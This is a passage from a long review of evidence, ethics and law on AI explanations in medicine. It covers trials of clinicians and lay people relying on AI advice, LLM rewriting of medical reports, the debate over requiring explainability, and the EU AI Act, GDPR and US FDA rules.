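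Bokov and colleagues summarise three larger randomised trials of physicians with access to AI, which also tested the whole system without isolating the effect of its explanations. In the first, from 2024, GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, from 2025, it improved physicians' work on patient-care tasks but took them more time. In the third, from 2026, an AI system improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician.

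The study of AICare comes closest to providing evidence from a deployed system. AICare estimates risks for dialysis patients and for women with multiple pregnancies, and displays a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors behind it and a summary written by an LLM. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* that the participating Chinese hospitals use it in their daily work, but they tested it on past cases in a quiet office, with 16 doctors, nurses and students.

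With AICare, participants' workload ratings fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100, and their confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. The researchers could compare accuracy for eight participants. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is not clearly a benefit, because clinicians who become more confident without becoming reliably more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

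Screen recordings suggested that senior clinicians checked the system's reasons more than junior ones did. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often, although only three juniors had usable recordings. In interviews, one clinician said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and a hormone called PTH had broadened her thinking. Another saw the LLM cite a digestive disease that the record showed the patient did not have, and said that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Mistakes this obvious are unlikely to do much harm, because clinicians notice them.

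A hospital could collect better evidence from its own alerts. Before the software displayed its advice, a nurse on a surgical ward could record whether she would call the doctor. The software would then give a reason for its advice in a random selection of cases. After enough alerts, the hospital could compare how often nurses relied on right and wrong advice, with and without reasons. It would be hard to tell which alerts had been right, because if a doctor responds to an alert and treats a patient in time to keep her out of intensive care, her record will look the same as if she had never needed help.

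## What stated reasons do for patients and the public

Most patients lack the training that clinicians can use to check an AI's reasons, even if clinicians don't always check. The nurse on the surgical ward might tell the woman that her fast breathing helped to set off the alert. The woman might find this clear and sensible but still be no better able to judge whether the alert was right.

A stated reason can affect a patient in four ways. She may like it, which researchers can measure by asking her to rate its clarity or tone. She may understand it, which they have to test with questions that have right and wrong answers. She may trust the AI's advice appropriately, relying on it when it is good and doubting it when it is bad. And she may make a better decision, such as seeing a doctor about a mole that needs attention. Researchers need to measure these effects separately because a patient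 can like an explanation she has misunderstood, or be persuaded of a wrong diagnosis by one she fully understands.

### Moles, melanomas and four kinds of explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on appropriate trust, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs twice, once with advice from an image classifier and once without. The advice was right for ten and wrong for two.

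The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when people had the advice.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with a heat map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction with similar images of the same condition | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
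| Prediction with a written explanation from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. People followed advice more readily when it came with text, whether or not the advice was right. The extra loss compared with a bare prediction was barely statistically significant, and the overall differences between formats were not significant.

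Average accuracy across all formats rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 83.3%, so on average these people would have done better by deferring to it more. Accuracy rose by about 11 points for harmless moles, which implies a rise of only about one point for melanomas. Recognising a harmless mole can spare a patient worry and an appointment, but it is less important than catching a melanoma, which can be fatal if missed.

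After the classifier made each prediction, a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote an explanation to justify it. In one case, the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described a sign that was absent. More often, they described one that was only partly present or hard to see, which an untrained reader would struggle to notice.

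Poor explanations in words also persuaded people more than poor explanations in pictures. When the advice was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as low in quality, people shown text did 11.7 points better than people shown heat maps. Being persuaded helped them only because the advice was right. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account for MIT, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

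### How far expertise protects the reader

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and report that wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, calls expertise a "firewall".

The experiment supports that description less strongly than it seems to. The physicians had a much harder task than the lay participants: they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for photographs drawn from 34 skin conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so deferring to it could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

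A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is fairer. The researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a physician who ignored the AI and failed to recognise the two or three conditions it got wrong would also count as deferential. Expertise probably protects people, but this experiment can't show by how much.

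Written explanations improved physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a bare prediction, though the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but for lay people given wrong advice, the match got worse.

According to Zewe, Xu attributes the contrast to how people use an explanation. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. The timing results fit Xu's view. When physicians saw the AI's advice and its written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher. The researchers therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This advice is harder for patients to follow, because many have no diagnosis in mind when they ask.

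### Lay ratings and physicians' ratings of the same answers

In the human part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask for medical advice. The three LLMs from their other experiments each answered every question. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
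|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians clearly preferred GPT-5's answers, while the lay people trusted all three models about equally. The paper concludes that lay ratings hardly separated the models, which is true of trust but not of whether an answer gave clear steps to take. Lay people ranked the models on clear steps in the same order as the physicians did, and the gap between first and last was 0.71 points, larger than the physicians' gap of 0.54 on accuracy.

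Lay people tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate (correlation −0.37) or more complete (−0.38). Fuller answers may contain more to take in. But each correlation is based on 30 answers, so the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.64. The researchers calculated 45 such correlations, and about two would look significant by chance even if lay and physician ratings were unrelated.

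The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, nine of the ten lived in Europe, and all were students or graduates. Their ratings can show that physicians and lay people sometimes judge answers differently, but the raters were too few and too alike to show how often patients would do so or which model serves patients best. The survey also defined a trustworthy answer as one that sounds "reliable and believable", which is close to the definition of plausibility. The raters did not have to decide whether to follow an answer, so the experiment did not test whether their trust was appropriate.

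### Medical reports in plain language

Researchers have much more evidence on the related use of LLMs to rewrite medical reports for patients. Many patients can now read their test results online, sometimes before a clinician has explained them.

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. Rewriting lowered the Flesch–Kincaid reading level of CT reports from US school grade 13.4 to 7.3, and that of X-ray and MRI reports to similar levels. Lay readers' ratings of their own understanding of the reports rose from 2.16 to 4.04 out of 5, but Alabed and colleagues warn that people's impressions don't always match what they have understood.

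Three newer papers tested comprehension with questions:

- Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, randomly assigned 576 people at a German hospital to read one of five documents, either as a physician wrote it or as ChatGPT rewrote it.
- Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, tested invented Italian hospital letters on 341 adults from the general public and 791 medical and nursing students. People with odd and even ages received different versions, which is not quite random assignment.
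- Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 online workers to the original or simplified version of one report.

| Study and document | Score with original | Score with rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and colleagues, MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Bert and colleagues, discharge letter, public | 2 out of 5 (median) | 4 out of 5 (median) |
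| Bert and colleagues, discharge letter, students | 3 out of 6 (median) | 4 out of 6 (median) |
| Alarifi and colleagues, brain MRI report | 5.61 out of 7 (mean) | 5.78 out of 7 (mean) |

Rewriting improved comprehension in all four comparisons, but by very different amounts. More than 80% of Alarifi and colleagues' participants had a degree, and those who read the original already scored about 80%, which left little room for improvement.

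A readability formula can be a poor guide to comprehension, as the Italian letters show. The rewritten letter for the public scored 48.6 on an Italian readability index, which rates it very slightly harder than the original at 49.9, yet readers' median comprehension score doubled. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for clearer organisation and explicit explanations as well as simpler language, and the index doesn't measure organisation or explanation.

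In both groups, however, the new letter did not significantly help people identify the date of their follow-up appointment, perhaps because a date is as clear in a technical letter as in a simple one. A patient who understands her diagnosis but misses her appointment may be no better off, and none of these experiments tracked what people did afterwards.

Anxiety was almost identical in Alarifi and colleagues' two groups, and people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious. The report described a stranger's brain, so the experiment can't show how patients would react to their own results.

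### Errors and omissions in the rewritten versions

In 13 of the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, 7.2% of rewritten reports contained an error, such as a wrong, missing or invented statement. Clinically significant errors appeared in 0.9% of reports in the two studies that counted them. At that rate, a hospital that sent out 500 rewritten reports a day would send four or five with an error that could affect the patient's care.

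Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each of their five documents ten times, and a checklist review found no missing medical information in any of the 50 versions. That sample is too small to rule out an occasional serious omission. Readers in the experiment also saw only versions that the researchers had checked, whereas a patient who pastes her own report into a chatbot gets whichever version it produces, unchecked.

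Longer documents may be harder to simplify. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts assessed GPT-4o's simplified versions of 20 cardiology summaries. They agreed that the versions were complete in 78% of ratings when GPT-4o rewrote the whole summary, and in 92% when it rewrote one section at a time. They agreed that the versions were harmless in 83% and 88% of ratings, respectively.

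Better models should make fewer mistakes. In Alabed and colleagues' analysis, clinicians rated GPT-4's accuracy 4.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.09 for GPT-3.5. Patients now have access to much stronger models than either, but they may check a rewritten report less carefully once errors become rare.

### Why explaining a report is different from explaining advice

A simplified radiology report and a reason for AI advice can look alike to a patient. "Your scan shows a small shadow on the lung, which is usually harmless" could be a plain-language version of what a radiologist wrote, or an AI's own reason for advising no further tests.

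Anyone with medical training can check a translation against the radiologist's report. Checking a stated reason in the same way would require a record of how the AI reached its advice, and for an LLM no such record exists in a form that people can simply read. The 7.2% error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often an LLM misreports its own reasons. It is more relevant when an LLM puts a table of feature attributions into words, because people can check the words against the table.

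The trials suggest that developers should test the wording of explanations with comprehension questions instead of relying on ratings or a readability score, and should check separately whether patients understand what to do next. For the ward alert, a researcher could ask patients what the computer had detected, how many people in 100 with that score need intensive care, and whether the computer had made a diagnosis.

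But the reports in the trials were meant to be accurate, so understanding them better was always an improvement. Advice can be wrong, and the experiment on moles shows what may happen when it is. A patient given a clear explanation of why her harmless mole is melanoma would do well on a comprehension test, but the better she understood it, the more frightened she might be.

### What patients want to be told

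Alabed and colleagues also summarise studies in which patients helped to design radiology reports. Patients wanted plain language matched to their reading level, a definite statement of whether a result was typical, and sections on what it meant for them and what would happen next. They valued sensitivity about bad news, and wanted to see the original report beside the simplified one to cross-check it or seek a second opinion. They supported AI-written explanations only if a clinician supervised them. In one study of 32 patients, trust averaged 4.09 out of 5 for the simplified reports and 4.48 for the radiologists' own.

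These wishes are about reports, but most would apply equally well to advice. Hardly any concern how the software works, which fits Ploug and Holm's argument that patients are often puzzled by something other than the model.

A clinician who passes on an AI's reason can answer questions and correct mistakes. The nurse on the ward can count the woman's breaths before telling her that they are too fast. But the clinician's involvement also makes the advice sound more certain. If a doctor says, "The computer thinks you have a clot, and so do I," the patient will reasonably count two opinions, but there is really only one if the doctor formed that view only after reading the AI's explanation. It would be more honest to say, "The computer suggested a clot, and when I examined you I found the same signs," if that is what happened.

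Developers of early systems rarely asked patients what they needed. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Shared Decision Making*, Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi, Cwintal and colleagues (2022) searched for studies up to May 2021 in which AI helped patients and clinicians reach a decision together, and found six papers. None reported involving patients or clinicians in the design or described how the developers had made the system explainable.

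### Readers whom the trials leave out

The people who most need a plain explanation are poorly represented in these experiments. Alabed and colleagues note that patients in their 38 studies tended to be younger, English-speaking and better educated. They also put the average reading age in the UK at about nine. The rewritten reports suit readers of 11 to 13, so many British adults would presumably still struggle with them. According to *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, the American Medical Association recommends grade 6 and the National Institutes of Health grade 7 to 8, so a CT report at grade 7.3 would meet only the National Institutes of Health recommendation.

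In the Italian experiment, people without a healthcare background had a median score of 1 out of 5 with the original letter, compared with 3 for people with one. With the rewritten letter, the medians were 3.5 and 4. The new version therefore helped people without a healthcare background more, although people with sufficient health literacy still scored higher.

Bert and colleagues also found that people whose first language wasn't Italian understood the original letter less well. They did not report such a gap for the rewritten letter, but everyone in the study had to be proficient in Italian, and the estimates for non-native speakers were imprecise. Of the 38 radiology studies, 29 produced reports in English. One included Spanish, Korean, Chinese and Swahili, and another included Hindi. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* (Garg, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026)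 describes a bilingual tool for cancer reports in India. As its title suggests, expert radiologists validated the tool, which can show whether a translation is accurate but not whether patients understand it.

Carers may need a different explanation from the patient's, especially when they decide on the patient's behalf. Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi and colleagues' review includes a system for parents deciding whether to continue, limit or stop intensive care for a newborn, and reports that clinicians found its predictions acceptably accurate. It would matter at least as much whether the parents understood the prediction and its uncertainty. The trials of rewritten reports tested people reading on their own behalf, so the results may not apply to someone making such a decision for a child.

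### Chatbots with no clinician in between

Many people now get medical explanations that no clinician has seen. DHInsights, a trade publication, cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which one in three people said they used AI for health advice.

Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people is relevant here, though it did not involve a conversation. Chatbot users can ask follow-up questions, which might expose a weak reason or produce several more to support it. They can also describe their symptoms and history, while participants in the experiment had only a photograph.

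Few users seem to protect themselves by checking sources. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against its source. They argue that step-by-step reasons make a chatbot look like an expert who has thought the matter through, and that asking models for such reasons "should be actively discouraged". They acknowledge that the evidence on deference outside clinical settings is still largely anecdotal.

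The mole experiment suggests that removing the reasons would solve only part of the problem. People who saw a prediction without an explanation still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong, about two-thirds of the loss among people who read an explanation. They also gained less when it was right. With an AI as accurate as this one, per 100 photographs, written explanations led to about four more correct answers where the AI was right and about one fewer where it was wrong. If the same effects held for less accurate systems, explanations would reduce the total number of correct answers once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and missing one melanoma could easily matter more than correctly identifying four harmless moles.

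A chatbot's wrong diagnosis can also make a later appointment harder. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced of a chatbot's diagnosis, so the doctor has to change their minds as well as find out what is wrong. Xu suggests there that a chatbot should instead help people prepare for the appointment by setting out what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what to ask.

Xu would also like health chatbots to be able to tell a user plainly, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." To do that usefully, a chatbot would need to estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong, because putting the same warning on every answer wouldn't help people tell the good ones from the bad.

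## Whether an explanation is owed, and what the law requires

Stated reasons inform some readers and mislead others, so it isn't obvious that anyone should have to provide them. Some ethicists believe that clinicians and patients have a right to reasons whenever AI influences care. Others would require proof that a system works and leave explanations optional.

### Consent, accountability and catching errors

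Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make a broad case for requiring explainability, with consent at its centre. A patient can properly accept or refuse a treatment only if she understands its nature and risks, and a doctor who can't explain an AI's recommendation may be unable to inform her. She may also need to know which outcome the developers optimised, because a model built to maximise survival could recommend the wrong treatment for someone who cares more about reducing suffering.

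In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) discusses an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which an accurate but opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Gerdes argues that without some account of the system's reasons, the doctor can't responsibly discuss the recommendation and the patient can't give informed consent.

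Opponents reply that patients need to know the risks, the benefits and the part AI played, but not how the model reached its output. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) found several versions of this reply in their review of the debate, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*. The reply is persuasive in the breast cancer case. The woman mostly needs to know her chances with and without the operation, what else she could choose, and how often the system is right. A list of feature attributions would not give her this information. She should also know whether the ranking was based only on survival, but the developer can disclose that once for all patients.

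Some argue that doctors need to understand the advice they follow because they are accountable for their mistakes. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors who can't question a system will obey it to avoid blame. Gerdes cites a Danish survey in which the public's first priority was that physicians remain responsible for treatment, and explainability came second.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues doubt that explanations help much with accountability. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), they point out that a post hoc explanation only approximates the function that produced the advice, so it can mislead an investigation. If the woman on the surgical ward died after a doctor ignored the alert, investigators would learn more about the software from its version, inputs and score than from its stated reasons. They would still need those reasons to judge the doctor, who had read them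 that night. A hospital should keep a record of the reasons it displayed, even if they later turn out to be unfaithful.

Explanations can also expose errors. Amann and colleagues describe a model that seemed to pick out high-risk patients from X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. It had learned to recognise the machine that staff used for intensive care patients, and it performed badly elsewhere. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The patients with asthma were at lower risk only because hospitals had treated them more intensively. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home, some of them might have died.

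Both cases support giving explanations to developers, who can look for such faults before any patient is involved, more strongly than they support giving reasons to a nurse at 4 a.m. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against requiring explainability. They accept that explanations can help people assess a model as a whole, but doubt that users can tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense.

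Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that this criticism applies mainly to images. Entries in a patient's record have clear meanings, unlike highlighted pixels. If an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction and report the problem if they are not. Enough reports could reveal a fault that affects many patients.

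That reply holds only if the explanation is faithful, and a clinician can't confirm that by checking the record. Amann and colleagues also concede that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as bias, and much less with random ones.

### Proven accuracy instead of reasons

Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it stabilises mood. Freyer and colleagues credit London (2019) with the argument that it is a double standard to require explanations for AI but not for treatments like this. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they accepted a plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence, and they stopped only after trials showed otherwise.

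Supporters of this view want regulators to require good trials instead of explanations, but many products have never had such a trial. Babic and colleagues, who favour trials for higher-risk devices, acknowledged in 2021 that most AI devices on the US market had reached it through a regulatory route that usually requires no trials. A hospital that accepts proven accuracy in place of explanations should first check that the product's accuracy has been proved.

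A requirement could also reduce accuracy if it ruled out the best models. Suppose a black box gives the right advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and a readable model does so in 880. If clinicians simply follow the advice, the readable model leads to 20 more mistakes. To make up for this, its reasons would have to help clinicians correct at least 20 more mistakes than they would by questioning the black box's advice. A trial could measure this directly by comparing clinicians who use each model. Comparing the models alone would miss how the reasons affect clinicians' decisions.

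Choosing an interpretable model may often be possible without reducing accuracy. Cinà and colleagues point to simple models that match complex ones, including one for predicting stroke. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice". One practical point in their favour is that even a very accurate system cannot help patients if clinicians refuse to use it.

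Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, dispute how people describe the trade-off, arguing that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it being an explanation. In their view, a complete record of the billions of calculations behind an LLM's diagnosis would explain it, and interpretation means turning that explanation into a more understandable one. This view wouldn't help the nurse directly, but it identifies the difficult step as simplifying the record without changing its meaning.

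Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital can insist on both trials and explanations. Explanations might make trials more efficient, because developers could discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs too. Patients can take many medicines without training, but AI advice is more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because someone has to understand how it can fail. A drug is also chemically the same in every hospital, whereas the ward model depends on local habits, so a trial in one hospital might provide little evidence of its accuracy in another.

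Babic and colleagues also object that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Changing a few pixels in an image can also change the explanation greatly, in ways that even an expert could not explain. They make an exception for rationing. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who received a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want a model designed from the outset so that people could understand it, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

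Cinà and colleagues answer that researchers constantly misread *p*-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests; the usual remedy is better training. The analogy is imperfect because a misread *p*-value may still be correct, whereas training can't fix an explanation that is itself wrong. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring (2026) make a better case in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They accept that these explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that the explanations can still improve users' functional understanding, or working sense of how the system behaves. A clinician could learn from approximate explanations that the ward model responds strongly to breathing rate, and use that knowledge well. Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, considers all these options and concludes that models designed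 to be interpretable are the most promising.

### How 44 papers divide

Freyer and colleagues searched for ethics papers published between 2016 and 2024 that took a position on whether medical AI must be explainable. Of the 44 papers they included, 17 argued that it must be and 27 argued against a general requirement.

Those totals overstate the opposition, because ten of the 27 opposing papers held that the need for an explanation depends on the context, such as how risky the decision is or whether patients have any alternative. That leaves 17 papers that would always require explainability, 10 that would sometimes require it and 17 that would not. Only three of the supporting papers insisted on models that are readable by design.

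Consent was the most common argument on both sides. Eight papers held that informed consent or shared decisions require explainability, and seven held that openness about things like risks, data and bias is enough. Part of this disagreement may be over what counts as an explanation, since some papers include openness about training data and accuracy and others don't.

The review shows which arguments ethicists use, but not which are right. It excluded surveys of patients and clinicians, and its search ended in April 2024, so it missed most of the evidence on reasons written by LLMs. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still describes the dispute as unresolved and recommends judging each tool in its setting. That seems sensible, since an algorithm that sorts referrals for knee scans hardly needs the same explanation as one that recommends removing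 both breasts.

### Doctors also justify decisions afterwards

A doctor who recognises a very sick patient at a glance may struggle to say how. Menon, Omar and colleagues note in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that physicians sometimes rely on intuition, and that their explanations can be partly justification, a story constructed afterwards to make the decision fit valid reasoning. If patients accept this from doctors, it may seem unfair to expect more from software.

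The comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients don't rely only on a doctor's account. A colleague can question her, a regulator can suspend her, and a court can hold her liable. Gerdes observes that the physician is accountable for mistakes and the AI is not. Other doctors also share her training, so they can often guess what she noticed and what she might have missed. It is much harder for them to guess what influenced an LLM, which might respond to a time stamp that no doctor would consider. A fault in a widely used model can also affect thousands of people at once, while one doctor's bad habit affects her own patients.

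In one way, a higher standard should be easier to meet for an LLM than for a doctor. A hospital can change the patient's sex in a case description and ask an LLM 50 times for a fresh opinion that isn't influenced by its earlier answers, whereas a doctor would remember the patient. It therefore makes sense to demand evidence about an AI's reasons that nobody could obtain from a person. This argument is separate from the reasons Barez and colleagues gave for treating the two differently.

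Menon and colleagues caution that any requirement invites minimal compliance, and they advise policymakers to ask for evidence that explanations work. Hospitals have already seen minimal compliance with informed consent, where patients sign forms without reading them. A law that required only "an explanation" could easily lead to a paragraph of generated text below every alert.

### The proposal to discourage reasons

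Lack and colleagues (November 2026) propose discouraging people from asking models for reasons, because of how models word their explanations. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model seem to deliberate. A reader who also believes that computers are more objective than people may let the model's judgement replace her own instead of weighing it as one piece of evidence. Lack and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations conflicted with known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

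They object to presenting chains of thought to users as explanations, but they don't want developers to abandon chains of thought, which can improve accuracy and help with monitoring. They would drop the objection only if researchers showed that such text was faithful, useful and able to help people reject wrong answers. The last condition matters because a faithful account of a mistake can still persuade people. Until then, they want strict limits in high-stakes settings and warnings in AI training courses.

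Lack and colleagues also raise a concern about professional standards. The law generally judges clinicians by what a reasonable physician would do, and a doctor who mistakes generated text for clinical reasoning may neglect the evidence about her patient. They argue this without testing it experimentally, and they say deference depends on the user and the task. The trials described earlier had mixed results. Generated text increased over-reliance in some, but people also followed wrong predictions that came with no reasons.

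A less drastic option is to present reasons as claims a reader can check. The software could display "Breathing rate 26 at 3.40 a.m., up from 16 at midnight (nursing chart)", with a link to the relevant guideline, instead of "I considered several possibilities and concluded that she is deteriorating". The first version doesn't suggest that the software has a mind, and the nurse can verify it. Similarly, Lack and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably use an AI summary of articles they have chosen if they check it against the originals.

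Even if every listed finding is checkable and true, the display can still mislead by leaving out one that points the other way. CORA's dermatologists mostly gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The display should therefore include evidence against the advice as well as for it. It should also separate facts about the patient from statements about what influenced the model, and include those statements only if someone has tested them.

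### European Union: the AI Act

Few laws distinguish between plausible and faithful reasons, so it helps to test each law with an example. The earlier sentence about the woman's falling blood pressure was plausible and medically correct, but her blood pressure did not affect the 34%.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act protects the organisation that uses a system, not the patient. It applies to high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices. Suppliers must make these systems transparent enough for a hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions they supply must cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output and remain aware of the risk of relying on it too much.

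Freyer and colleagues read the Act as requiring either explanation methods or models that are readable by design. The text requires less than that, because it names no technique and qualifies the duty with "where applicable". They also quote the 2021 draft, which required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final version requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. A supplier could probably comply without giving reasons for individual scores, if the hospital could tell what a score meant and when to distrust it. The blood pressure sentence would be hard to defend under Article 13, because it would lead staff to misinterpret the output.

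Article 86 gives only some patients a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III of the Act and significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

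Annex III lists emergency patient triage, decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not medical devices in general. If triage software put a patient at the back of an emergency department queue, the patient could therefore use Article 86. The article generally wouldn't cover a patient whose tumour an AI missed on a scan. It probably doesn't cover the ward alert either, although a lawyer might argue that ranking inpatients by urgency is a form of triage.

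The hospital could answer a request under Article 86 largely by describing its procedure: the software assigned a low priority, a nurse reviewed it, and nobody changed it. That answer would be true but would not explain why the software assigned a low priority. Courts have not settled whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for the model's output, but if they do, an invented reason would not meet the requirement.

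*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the amendment also delayed, so it is uncertain whether a patient could rely on it before December 2027.

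### European Union: data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

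The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The earlier counterfactual, "With a normal lactate, the estimate would have been 16%", is an explanation of that kind. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

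Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring that an explanation be both understandable and an accurate account of what happened. The blood pressure sentence would not meet this requirement. An organisation that let an LLM make such decisions alone might struggle to comply, because it may not be able to find out which principles the model applied.

The right is narrow in medicine, however. It mainly concerns decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, whereas on the ward a nurse and a doctor decide. But the court had ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as the decision if the people who receive it rely on it heavily. The right might therefore cover software that moves patients down a waiting list if staff approve every change without reading it.

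### United States

US federal law contains no general right to an explanation of medical AI advice. The nearest equivalent is a condition for exempting software from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt if they can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify.

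The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The agency expects an exempt product to describe in plain language its intended use, general method, underlying data and validation results. The product should also display the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unusual data. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions is still unlikely to be exempt, because professionals have too little time to review its advice independently. The ward alert would almost certainly count as a device.

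If software fails the test, it can still be legal, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. A supplier can provide that evidence without explaining each prediction. The test creates an awkward incentive, because a convincing paragraph of explanation may help a product avoid review. The blood pressure sentence shouldn't satisfy the statute, because it is not the basis of the 34%. But neither a professional who read the sentence nor an official who looked only at the screen could know that.

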